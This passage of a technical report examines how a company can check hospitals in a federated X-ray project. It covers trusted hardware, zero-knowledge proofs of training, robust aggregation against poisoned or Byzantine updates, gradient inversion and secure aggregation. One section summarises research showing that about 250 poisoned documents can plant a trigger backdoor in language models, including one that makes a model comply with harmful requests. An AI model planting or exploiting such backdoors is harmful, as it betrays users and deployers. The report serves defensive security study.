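This also makes it harder for G to cheat in the quality checks that run at the hospitals. If the checking program and the training program both run in exclaves, the auditor can see whether they used the same dataset and whether the results came from the checking program. G can then cheat only by altering the records before either program runs, which Guo and colleagues do not try to detect.

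Guo and colleagues tested the system with four data holders and six models, from a five-layer image network to a language model with 124 million parameters. Training was less than 12% slower than without protection. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, and an auditor could check the records of 100 sites over 1,000 rounds in 19 seconds. A cleaning program that removed abusive text added 2%. True exclaves need a change to the chip's built-in software that only the manufacturer can make, so the team imitated them on unmodified AMD chips, with slightly weaker security.

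### When the site owns the machine

Cloud customers use trusted hardware to protect their data from the company that runs the servers, and that company risks its reputation if someone opens a server to tamper with it. In a federation, the hospital being checked, G, owns the machine, and its staff have physical access to it at any time.

In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that undermined attestation on current Intel and AMD processors and on Nvidia's graphics chips, as SecurityWeek reported. The processor makers replied that their products do not protect against such attacks. AMD planned no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel did not change its position, according to its *TEE.fail* (2025). In December 2025 AMD did release fixes for a separate problem that also requires physical access, but it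 still treated that problem as outside what the product promises, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

Intel (2025) advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected, and adds that owners can prove which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that machines in guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because the attacker has to install a device in the machine.

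The company could therefore accept signatures only from data centres that the hospitals do not run. G's images would then have to leave G's building, which is what the federation was meant to avoid. A compromise would be to keep a third party's locked machine on G's premises and have it inspected regularly.

Hospital C has no wish to deceive anyone, so signed records from its own server are good evidence that it ran the agreed cleaning program and configured the training correctly. For hospital G, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the records are to fake. Guo and colleagues' design does not defend against advanced physical attacks because of the cost and expertise they require. A hospital that altered some of its data to look better might never attempt such an attack, but one with a serious financial motive could hire someone to carry it out.

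### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is as reliable on G's own computer as anywhere else, because its validity does not depend on the machine that produced it. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models built from decision trees, gives the definition. A proof of training must have three properties:

- **Completeness.** An honest site can always produce a valid proof.
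- **Soundness.** Any site that produces a valid proof must know a dataset that matches the commitment, and the model must be what the training program produces from it.
- **Zero knowledge.** The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

To prove that it trained on the data it declared, the site turns the training into a very long list of simple operations on whole numbers. In *zkDL* (2023), the trainer commits to the examples, the labels and the starting parameters, and then proves that every operation follows from them. The proof has to cover the model's calculation on each batch, the gradients and the parameter updates. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, training is orders of magnitude more complex than using a finished model, and therefore much harder to prove.

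The reported time to prove one training step varies enormously. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL takes less than a second on GPUs for a network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes about 15 minutes per step for a network of roughly the same size, though its proof does not grow as training continues.

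If the pneumonia model also has 10 million parameters, hospital A, with 800 steps per round, would need less than 14 minutes to prove each round at zkDL's speed. At Kaizen's speed it would need 200 hours per round, or 500 days for 60 rounds. The longest time that *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites is on the order of 100 hours, for a proof that a model was trained on small pictures with added noise to protect privacy.

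Some papers handle larger models, but their proofs cover less. Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds for the main operations of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Their proof shows that a committed model reaches a certain score on test data chosen by an auditor, but it does not cover the training or the training data. The company holds the model and can measure the score itself, so this proof would be no use to it. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers every part of a training step, but only for a method that keeps most of a language model fixed and trains a small addition to it. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) uses proofs from sites to help the coordinator select among them, but its federation trained a model with only 1,000 parameters.

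Existing proof systems also don't check exactly the calculation that a site normally runs. Graphics chips work with approximate decimals, whereas these systems check a version rounded to fit whole numbers. A hospital that trained in the usual way would have a slightly different update from the one it can prove, so it has to train with the rounded arithmetic from the start. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof system in which the prover and the verifier both calculate approximately, and the verifier still learns that the answer is close to the exact one. The result is theoretical so far.

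The most useful variant for the company may be ZkAudit, which the *Crypto x AI* survey describes. The site first commits to its dataset and model and proves that the model came from training on that dataset. An auditor can later request any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that the result is correct. In 2028, the company could ask how many of A's training images came from children, even if nobody thought of the question in 2026, and A could not alter the figure. The answer would still depend on A having recorded the ages correctly.

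### Choosing between them

| Route | What it shows | Who or what the company must trust | Reported cost | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay by an outsider | The replayed steps match the sealed records; false steps elsewhere may escape | The outsider, who sees some of the images | The replayed steps, plus storage for checkpoints | 14 billion parameters for replay alone and 7 billion for a complete audit, with only a small part of each model trained (Xia and colleagues) |
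| Replay by a program at the site | The same | The program, which the site must be unable to alter | Up to 1.19 times the training time | About 2 billion parameters (Liu and Sharma) |
| Exclaves | The agreed programs ran on the committed data in every round | The chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the machine | Less than 12% slower | 124 million parameters (Guo and colleagues) |
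| Zero-knowledge proofs | Every step is correct, in rounded arithmetic | Standard cryptographic assumptions | From under a second to 15 minutes per step | About 10 million parameters for full training |

The pneumonia model is probably small enough for any of these methods, so the company can choose according to how much it trusts each hospital. Signed records add little overhead, so the company can require them from all ten hospitals, and they may be enough for nine. If the company has doubts about G, it can add a zero-knowledge proof or an on-site replay. The proof covers every step, and G cannot defeat it by tampering with its server. The replay covers only a sample of steps, but it lets a person inspect the data. If G altered 500 of its 5,000 records before committing to them, a radiologist who read the 500 images from ten replayed steps would see about 50 altered ones and could ask for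 the originals.

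## Limiting the harm from poisoned data and dishonest sites

A hospital can prove that it trained on the data it declared and still have trained on bad data. The company therefore needs protection that works whatever is wrong with a hospital's records. One option is robust aggregation, which changes the rule for combining the ten updates so that no single hospital can move the model far. Its success depends on what the bad hospital does and how much the good ones differ from one another.

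### Errors, poisoning and Byzantine sites

| Kind of fault | What the site does | Example | Would a proof of training reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Trains as agreed on records it believes are right | C's 400 wrong labels | No |
| Data poisoning | Trains as agreed on records that somebody corrupted on purpose | G relabels 500 sick patients as healthy | No, if G did so before committing to the data |
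| Model poisoning | Sends a false update, whatever its records contain | G reverses its update and multiplies it by 20 | Yes |
| Byzantine behaviour | Sends anything at all, through fault or malice | A server sends random numbers, or two hospitals plan their updates together | Yes, whenever the update did not come from the committed data |

The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 puzzle by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport and colleagues, in which generals must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. Most defences assume Byzantine sites because that assumption covers every other case in the table.

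Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues observed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that participants cannot check whether another participant's update was correctly computed on real data. Proofs of training now make this check possible for small models, so a dishonest hospital can cheat only by poisoning its data.

Restricting dishonest sites to poisoning their data can limit the harm they do. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that Byzantine sites can harm a model's performance on new cases more than poisoned data can. A site that poisons its data must choose the records before training starts, whereas a Byzantine site can watch the training and adapt. The proof applies when at least a third of the sites are bad. For smaller shares, such as three hospitals in ten, they relied on numerical experiments.

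An attacker who wants to ruin the model lowers its overall accuracy, which the company can measure on its own X-rays. An attacker could instead plant a backdoor, which leaves overall accuracy unchanged. For example, G could add a small white square to the corner of some pneumonia X-rays and label them "no pneumonia". The finished model might then miss pneumonia whenever the square appears and work normally otherwise. It would still pass the company's test, because none of the 3,000 test images contain the square.

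### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose the model has a single parameter and each hospital's update is one number, the change it wants. To keep the arithmetic simple, each hospital counts equally:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −20 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The mean is −0.9, so the model moves in the opposite direction from the other nine hospitals' updates. Those nine numbers add up to 11, so G can produce any mean $U$ by sending $10U - 11$. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the coordinator combines updates using any fixed weighting, a single Byzantine site can dictate the outcome.

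The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when the number of sites is even. Here it is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. If the company drops one value at each end, it removes G's −20 and J's 3.0, and the remaining eight average 1.0. In a real model, the coordinator repeats this for every parameter, so it may drop J's value for one parameter and keep it for the next.

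Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and keeps only one. With $n$ sites, of which at most $f$ are bad, it works as follows:

1. For each update, find the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The total is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard all the others.

Here $n$ is the number of sites, whereas in the averaging formula earlier it was the number of images. The proof that Krum works requires $n$ to be greater than $2f+2$, so ten hospitals can tolerate three bad ones but not four. With $f=3$, each update has five neighbours. A's neighbours are D, which has the same value, and four others 0.1 away, so A scores 0.04. J scores 18.5 and G about 2,188. D ties with A, and the company takes A's update because it comes first in the list.

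Krum ignores distant updates to guard against collusion. Suppose the company instead picked the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and hospital I colluded with G by sending −1.1. The company would choose −1.1, because it is the mean of the ten numbers and therefore has the smallest total. Krum would not choose it, because its score of 21.3 is not the lowest.

Krum uses only one hospital's update and discards the other nine. MultiKrum, a variant that practitioners often prefer, averages several of the updates with the best scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Its guarantee for MultiKrum is never worse than the one for Krum, and it is better in realistic conditions.

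The next table shows how much power each rule leaves to G, if the other nine hospitals send the numbers above and G may send whatever it likes:

| Rule | Result when G sends −20 | Results that G can bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.9 | Any number |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.275 |
| Krum with $f=3$ | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

These ranges are narrow, but the mean of the nine hospitals other than G is 1.22. When G sends −20, all three robust rules return 1.0 because they treat J the same way as G.

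Since each hospital counts once, G gains nothing by overstating how many images it has. But A's 40,000 images count for no more than J's 5,000. The company could weight the median by size, but then A, B and any third hospital would together have a majority of the weight.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how little harm the bad sites need do. With $K$ sites holding $N$ records each, and a share $\delta$ of the sites bad, the smallest achievable error in the parameters is of the order

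$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}}$$

The fraction on the left is the error that the bad sites add, and the one on the right is the ordinary error from having a limited number of records. With ten hospitals of 10,000 images each, one of them bad, these are about 0.001 and 0.003 respectively, ignoring constant factors. Yin and colleagues showed that the trimmed mean achieves this error rate for problems with a single best solution, and that the median does too if each site has enough records.

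The harm from bad sites falls as $N$ grows because honest sites with more data agree more closely, so a false update must be closer to theirs to go unnoticed. But Yin and colleagues assumed that every site draws its records from the same population. J's records come from a different population, so collecting more of its X-rays would not bring its updates any closer to A's.

### A floor under the error

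Suppose nine hospitals send 1.0 and one sends 3.0. The company knows that one of the ten is dishonest, but not which. There are two possibilities:

- The hospital that sent 3.0 is dishonest, and the average of the honest hospitals is 1.0.
- The hospital that sent 3.0 is J, and one of the other nine is dishonest and has copied the rest. The honest average is then 1.22.

The company receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both. The best compromise is 1.11, which is wrong by 0.11 either way. If three hospitals are dishonest and three send 3.0, the honest average could be 1.0 or 1.86, and the unavoidable error rises to 0.43.

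Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this problem into a theorem. For any training method, there are sites for which

$$\text{excess error} \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\delta\,\zeta^{2}}{\mu}$$

The excess error is the gap between the resulting model's average error at the honest sites and the lowest average error that any model could have there. As before, $\delta$ is the share of bad sites. The quantity $\zeta^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest site's gradient and the average honest gradient, so it measures how much the data differ between honest sites. The parameter $\mu$ measures how steeply the error rises around the best model, and $c$ is a constant. The formula does not depend on the length of training, so the company cannot get below the floor by running more rounds.

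J raises this floor a great deal. In the ten-number example, the variance of the nine values other than G's is about 0.41, but it would have been about 0.013, roughly thirty times smaller, if J had sent 1.0. J has done nothing wrong, but its value makes it harder to protect the model from G. This is because a coordinator cannot tell bad sites from honest ones whose data give unusual errors, as *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains in general terms.

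Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found a tighter floor, which allows the honest sites' disagreement to grow with the size of the overall gradient. Writing $\rho$ for the rate of that growth, they proved that

$$\text{excess error} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+\rho^{2})f}\cdot\zeta^{2}$$

For ten hospitals, the fraction in the middle takes these values:

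| Bad hospitals | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | No method works |

Researchers had put the breaking point at half the sites until Allouah and colleagues showed that it is a share of $1/(2+\rho^2)$, which is a third when $\rho = 1$. A company that relies on Krum's condition alone might think it had some margin with three bad hospitals in ten, but the error floor could be 21 times as high as with one bad hospital.

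Sites can also reduce the error from random sampling. Each training step uses a random batch of images, so even honest hospitals with identical patients would send slightly different updates. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that this error goes away if each site sends momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. The error from differences between the sites' data remains, and their bounds show that it is unavoidable for this kind of training, with or without momentum.

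The floor describes the worst case. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) notes that the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues concerns problems with a bowl-shaped error curve, which has one lowest point, and does not automatically carry over to other measures of success. Neural networks do not have such simple curves. In a small test by Allouah and colleagues with seven honest sites and three bad ones, training succeeded against four well-known attacks, even though each honest site held only one data point, different from those at the other honest sites.

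Karimireddy and colleagues also found a condition under which the floor does not apply. If one model can fit every honest site's data at once, the honest updates converge as training proceeds, and a false one becomes easier to spot. They think large neural networks typically meet this condition. J's older scanners might then do no lasting harm, since a large enough network can learn to read both kinds of image.

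Inconsistent labels are harder to get around, because no model can match both hospitals' labels if they would label the same X-ray differently. A common labelling protocol therefore also helps the company defend against G.

### Attacks that stay within the honest range

Robust rules target unusual updates, so a careful attacker sends ordinary ones, most simply by copying an honest site. Suppose that H and I were dishonest too, and that G, H and I all sent 0.8, the same as F. The seven honest hospitals' updates average 1.29. The plain mean of all ten is closest to this, at 1.14, compared with 0.95 for the median and 0.93 for the trimmed mean with three values dropped at each end. No filter could reject 0.8 without also rejecting F's update.

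Karimireddy and colleagues tested this attack, which they call mimic, on a model that reads handwritten digits. Five of 25 sites copied an honest one, and each honest site held only some of the digits. In a separate test there were no bad sites at all, but some digits were much rarer than others. The table gives the share of test digits that the model read correctly:

| Rule | No bad sites | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, updates first averaged in pairs |
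|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Krum and the median did badly even when nobody was attacking, because they ignored the sites that held the rare digits. A company that adopted the median as a precaution could therefore lose more accuracy than it would have lost to an attacker.

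Centred clipping did much better. The company starts from a guess, such as the previous round's result, moves any update more than a set distance away back to that distance, and takes the mean. With a guess of 1.0 and a distance of 0.5, J's 3.0 becomes 1.5, G's −20 becomes 0.5, and the mean is 1.0. J still has some influence, although no more than G. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend this rule for practical use, but somebody has to choose the distance, and how to set it automatically remained an open question.

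The last column shows the effect of bucketing, in which the coordinator shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the rule to the averages. The averages differ less from one another than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to discard an honest site. However, one bad update spoils its whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing can multiply the share of bad inputs by the size of the groups. If three of the ten hospitals were bad, random pairing would put them in three different pairs two-thirds of the time, spoiling three of the five averages.

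*Fixing by Mixing* recommends averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead. If the company expects one bad hospital, it replaces each hospital's number with the mean of that number and the eight closest to it. G's −20 is too far from the other numbers to enter their averages, so the other nine hospitals all get 1.22. The trimmed mean of the results is also 1.22, which is correct and includes J's number.

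G can respond by sending −0.5, which is closer than J's 3.0 to the values from each of the other eight hospitals. Their averages then include G instead of J, and the result is 0.83, so G does more damage by sending a less extreme number.

Real attacks work the same way, but with millions of parameters. Some add a push in every round that is too small to notice but builds up over time. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes others that keep the length and direction of a false update close to those of honest ones, or alter only the few parameters that matter most. An attacker may also behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust. Zhang and colleagues warn that well-made false updates can be more alike than honest ones, so a filter that looks for the tightest cluster may keep the attackers and throw out the honest sites.

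Their own defence needs at least two sites that the coordinator knows to be honest. It also generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest cluster, which can link an outlying honest site to the rest. In tests on digits, photographs and news recommendation, it did better than earlier defences whether the share of attackers was low or high. The company could use this defence if, for example, an outside radiologist had checked A and D, which gives it another reason to pay for those checks.

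Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, report an average loss of accuracy below 4% under a range of poisoning attacks. Their rule excludes updates that point in a different direction from the rest. It keeps the number of exclusions secret from the sites, so that an attacker cannot learn by trial and error how much its updates can differ without being excluded. A loss of four percentage points would mean 120 more mistakes by the pneumonia model on the company's 3,000 test images. The rule might also exclude J, whose update is likely to point in an unusual direction.

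### How strong real attackers are

Laboratory studies often assume a powerful attacker. In the Byzantine model, up to half of the sites are bad, and they know what every honest site has sent and act together. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) questions how realistic this is for federated learning as companies run it. It finds that the plain mean holds up well against poisoning in such systems, where the bad sites may be fewer than one in a thousand.

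Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that this conclusion rests on a very small share of bad sites and has no theory behind it. They still reach a similar conclusion for one attack, in which bad sites corrupt their labels but otherwise train as agreed. They prove that if the honest sites' data differ enough, the plain mean does better than the leading robust rules, and no method can beat the mean by more than a constant factor, whatever the share of poisoned sites. Their experiments, with 10% of the sites poisoned, agreed with this.

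The reason is that wrong labels can change an update only by a limited amount. A site can invent an update of −20, but real training on wrong labels cannot produce an update much more extreme than the labels allow. A robust rule protects against unlimited damage but discards honest sites like J. When the damage is limited anyway, that protection is not worth losing the honest sites.

Neither side's assumptions fit the ten hospitals exactly. One bad hospital is 10% of the federation, a hundred times the share in the reassuring study, so the company cannot rely on the federation's size for protection. But G knows less than a laboratory attacker because it does not receive the other hospitals' updates. Under plain averaging, it can subtract its own contribution from the change in the shared model to work out the other nine hospitals' average, but not the individual numbers it would need to displace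 J with confidence.

The choice of rule therefore depends on what the company can prevent by other means. If every hospital has to supply a proof of training, none can send a false update, but a hospital can still train on bad data. For mislabelled data, the result of Peng and colleagues favours the plain mean, which keeps J. If the company has no such proofs, G might send anything, and clipping offers some protection while only modestly disadvantaging J.

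### A fixed number of poisoned records

A very small site may be able to do a lot of harm by planting a backdoor, although the limits so far, which all depend on the share of bad sites, suggest otherwise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model.

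Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each made of an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be far more text for a large model.

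Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they adapted finished models to new tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the number of clean ones.

If the result held for the pneumonia model, G would need to alter 250 of its 5,000 X-rays. That is 0.25% of the federation's images, and a clinic with 1,000 images could supply as many. Adding more honest hospitals would not help much. Site 48 caused no visible harm in the brain tumour project, but that finding offers little reassurance here because it concerned accuracy on ordinary scans, not backdoors.

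The comparison calls for caution because Souly and colleagues worked with language models and pooled text, and 250 is not a universal number. They tested simple backdoors, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether one would survive the safety training given to commercial language models.

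Federated training could make the attack harder or easier. The company gives G's update a weight of 0.05, and the other nine hospitals train on clean images in every round, which should weaken the backdoor. But G can train on the same 250 images in all 60 rounds. If it does not have to prove how it trained, it can also multiply its update by 20 to cancel out the small weight. Clipping would stop the multiplication, but G could still train on the altered images.

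A median may remove a crude backdoor, because the other nine hospitals have no reason to move the parameters that G wants to move. It protects less well against backdoors that target unusual cases. If few honest hospitals have X-rays of patients with a rare lung disease, few honest updates will counteract G's for those patients. Karimireddy and colleagues do not address backdoors of this kind and describe the problem as open.

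A small site, such as a hospital with 5% of the images, can do little harm to overall accuracy if the company limits its influence, so a light check of its records may be enough to guard against that. But it could plant a backdoor about as easily as A could, so the company has no good reason to exempt it from inspections that might find altered images.

### What a limit on influence proves

If a notified body asks the company how it knows that G's records are genuine, its use of a trimmed mean does not answer the question. The trimmed mean is still useful because it prevents G alone from pushing any parameter beyond the range of the other hospitals' values, provided the company guessed the number of bad hospitals correctly.

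The method of Lesaignoux and colleagues lets the hospitals and outside auditors check that the company applied its rule correctly. The company publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it compared the updates, excluded those below the threshold and averaged the rest. This protects J against a company that quietly drops J's updates without following the rule. If the rule excludes J, the proof will still be valid, and the company will know less about how the model treats J's patients.

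These rules also require somebody to compare the individual updates, which federations that hide them from the coordinator make much harder.

Even when the company can see every update, it is only comparing the hospitals with one another. If all ten had bought the same labelling software and it mistook old scars for pneumonia, their updates would be very similar. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum would not filter out the error, and the model would learn to label scars as pneumonia.

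## Secure aggregation and the loss of site-by-site evidence

Robust rules work only if somebody can compare the ten updates. Many federations prevent this by hiding each site's update from the coordinator, because an update can reveal some of the records used to compute it.

### What an update can give away

The best-known attack is gradient inversion, in which the coordinator tries to rebuild a training image from the gradient it produced. A hospital that returns new parameters instead of gradients gains little protection. As *Differential Privacy* (2025) explains, an attacker can estimate the gradient from the change in the parameters if it knows the learning rate, which the company sets itself. The company could then proceed as follows:

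1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient $g(x)$ that this image $x$ would produce.
3. Compare it with the hospital's gradient $g^{*}$.
4. Adjust the pixels to bring the two closer, and repeat about ten thousand times.

The attack looks for the image that minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle g(x),\, g^{*} \rangle}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\, \lVert g^{*} \rVert}$$

The fraction equals one when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, so one minus the fraction is near zero when the image would have changed the model in nearly the same direction as the patient's X-ray. The attacker often doesn't have to guess the label, because the signs of the gradient in the model's last layer can reveal it.

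*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested how well gradient inversion works on current image models. The test favoured the attacker, who knew the label and saw the result of a single training step on a single image. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern classifiers at their normal resolution, and adding a second image to the batch left only noise from that classifier. In the hospital case, G takes 100 steps of 50 images each before it sends anything.

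An older network, ResNet-18, did leak in one of its two common versions, which differ only in the order of operations inside each block. Valadi and colleagues warn that typical medical-imaging set-ups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the vulnerable ones, so the study's conclusions do not cover them. They also excluded attackers who already have a model of what the images look like, which the company could build from its 3,000 X-rays.

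Text seems to be easier to recover, at least for a dishonest coordinator. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026) simulated six sites training a small language model on clinical text. The coordinator inserted an extra module into the model and saw each site's unprotected update. It recovered 27% to 75% of the 32-token passages word for word. For discharge summaries with one tokeniser, the share fell from 64.7% with batches of 64 passages to 27.3% with batches of 256.

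The extra module made up about 1.4% of the model's parameters, so a hospital would notice it by comparing the model with its published description. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the parameters before local training begins, and argues that with such checks dishonest coordinators are not a serious threat in practice.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that each provider's parameters might contain sensitive information that the other could extract, and the project was not extended.

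### Masks that cancel out

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. Federated averaging needs only the sum. In the most common version, pairwise masking, every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose that A, B and C hold the updates 5, 7 and 9. A and B share the mask 100, A and C share 40, and B and C share 25.

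| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +100, +40 | 145 |
| B | 7 | −100, +25 | −68 |
| C | 9 | −40, −25 | −56 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The company receives the last column and adds it up. Real systems draw the masks from an enormous range and keep only the remainders after dividing by a fixed number, so 145 could equally well be the masked form of any update. Each pair of participants needs a mask for every parameter and generates these masks from a short shared key. Ten hospitals need 45 keys. A million phones would need about 500 billion, so protocols for phones pair each device with only a few others.

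To weight the average, each hospital multiplies its update by its number of images before masking it, and the company divides the sum by the total number of images. If the hospitals mask their counts too, the company sees only the total. G's false claim of 20,000 images would then raise the total from 100,000 to 115,000, but the company couldn't trace the excess to G. The company should therefore ask for unmasked counts.

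When only two parties contribute updates, summing them protects neither party from the other, because each can subtract its own update from the total. Masking would therefore not have addressed the Swedish authority's concern.

### When a hospital drops out

If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed their masks, the company receives 145 and −68. They add up to 77 instead of 12 because the total still includes C's masks of 40 and 25.

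Protocols deal with this through secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a fixed number of them can restore it and fewer reveal nothing. Suppose the key from which C generates its masks is 12. Before the round, C picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line $12 + 3x$. It gives A the value at $x=1$ (15) and B the value at $x=2$ (18). Either value alone is consistent with every possible key, but together they determine the line, and its value at $x=0$ is the key. If C disappears, A and B send their pieces to the company, which rebuilds the key, regenerates the masks 40 and 25, and subtracts them from 77 to get 12. With a curve of higher degree, a federation of ten could require seven pieces instead of two.

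The repair creates a risk if C's −56 arrives late, because a company that has already rebuilt C's masks can add 65 and recover C's original value of 9. Protocols therefore give each hospital an additional private mask. The other hospitals help the company remove either C's shared masks or C's private mask, but never both.

### What the company can no longer check

In the ten-number example from the discussion of robust rules, G sent −20, J sent 3.0 and the other eight sent between 0.8 and 1.2. Under masking, the company sees only the total, −9. It can tell that something is wrong, but not who is responsible. If G sends 0.7 instead, the total is 11.7 and nothing looks wrong.

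The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the separate numbers, as do tests that measure one hospital's distance from the shared model or its effect on accuracy. The company also can't keep G's updates for later investigation. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2024) describes the two aims as seemingly needing opposite approaches, since one conceals the updates and the other analyses them.

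Testing defences separately makes it easy to overlook conflicts between them. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* uses secure aggregation against attempts to identify training records and the median against poisoned updates, each in its own scenario. A hospital federation could not simply combine the two, because a coordinator that sees only the sum of the sites' updates cannot compute their median.

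The company still sees whatever the hospitals calculate themselves and report openly. The brain tumour federation found the faulty outlines at Site 48 from the site's low scores on its own images, and masking would not have hidden those scores. A hospital could also attach a proof of training to a masked update. Apart from such proofs, the company has to trust the hospitals' reports, which works better for C than for G.

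### Proving that an update is small

A hospital can prove properties of its update without revealing the update itself. The simplest useful thing to prove is that the update is no larger than an agreed limit, which stops a site from multiplying its update by 20.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with three earlier ones. RoFL (2021) checks an update's length and its largest entry, but the coordinator has to abandon the round if it finds a cheating site. EIFFeL (2022) can also enforce other checks and continues without the cheating site, but each site's work grows with the square of the number of sites. ACORN (2023) has one version that abandons the round and another that identifies the cheating sites. The second version needs about 9 to 13 exchanges of messages with 500 to 2,000 sites.

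Armadillo needs three rounds of communication, however many sites take part. Each site encrypts its update with its own key and commits to both the key and the update. It then proves that the encryption matches the commitments and that the update is within the limits. The coordinator drops any site whose proof fails and adds up the remaining encrypted updates. A committee of sites helps it recover the sum of the keys, which it uses to decrypt only the sum of the updates. The coordinator also learns which sites failed the check, which it would not learn from masking alone.

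Producing the proofs for an update of about 16,000 parameters takes about 15 seconds on one processor core of a recent computer. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a hospital would need about two and a half hours per round for a model with 10 million parameters, or six days for 60 rounds. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and large federations. Their tested version uses a committee of 512 sites, so the ten hospitals would have to share their keys differently, perhaps through the simpler arrangement that Ma and colleagues rejected as too demanding for large federations.

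Even with the proof, a dishonest site can send any value within the limits. Suppose the company sets the limit at 3.5 so that J's 3.0 fits. G can no longer send −20, but it can send −3.5, which lowers the average of the ten sites to 0.75. The average would be about 1.2 if G were honest.

G can also follow the agreed training procedure with false labels. If it relabels 500 sick patients as healthy and trains for the required 100 steps, it gets an update of 0.7, where its true records would have given 1.0. The update is small and well formed, and the proof is valid. Lowering the limit to 2.0 would make matters worse, because J would have to shrink its honest update from 3.0 to 2.0 while G's 0.7 would still pass unchanged.

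### Running robust rules on encrypted updates

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the trimmed mean, Krum and similar rules to encrypted updates. It splits the decryption key among at least two servers, so all of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. The updates stay private as long as one server is honest.

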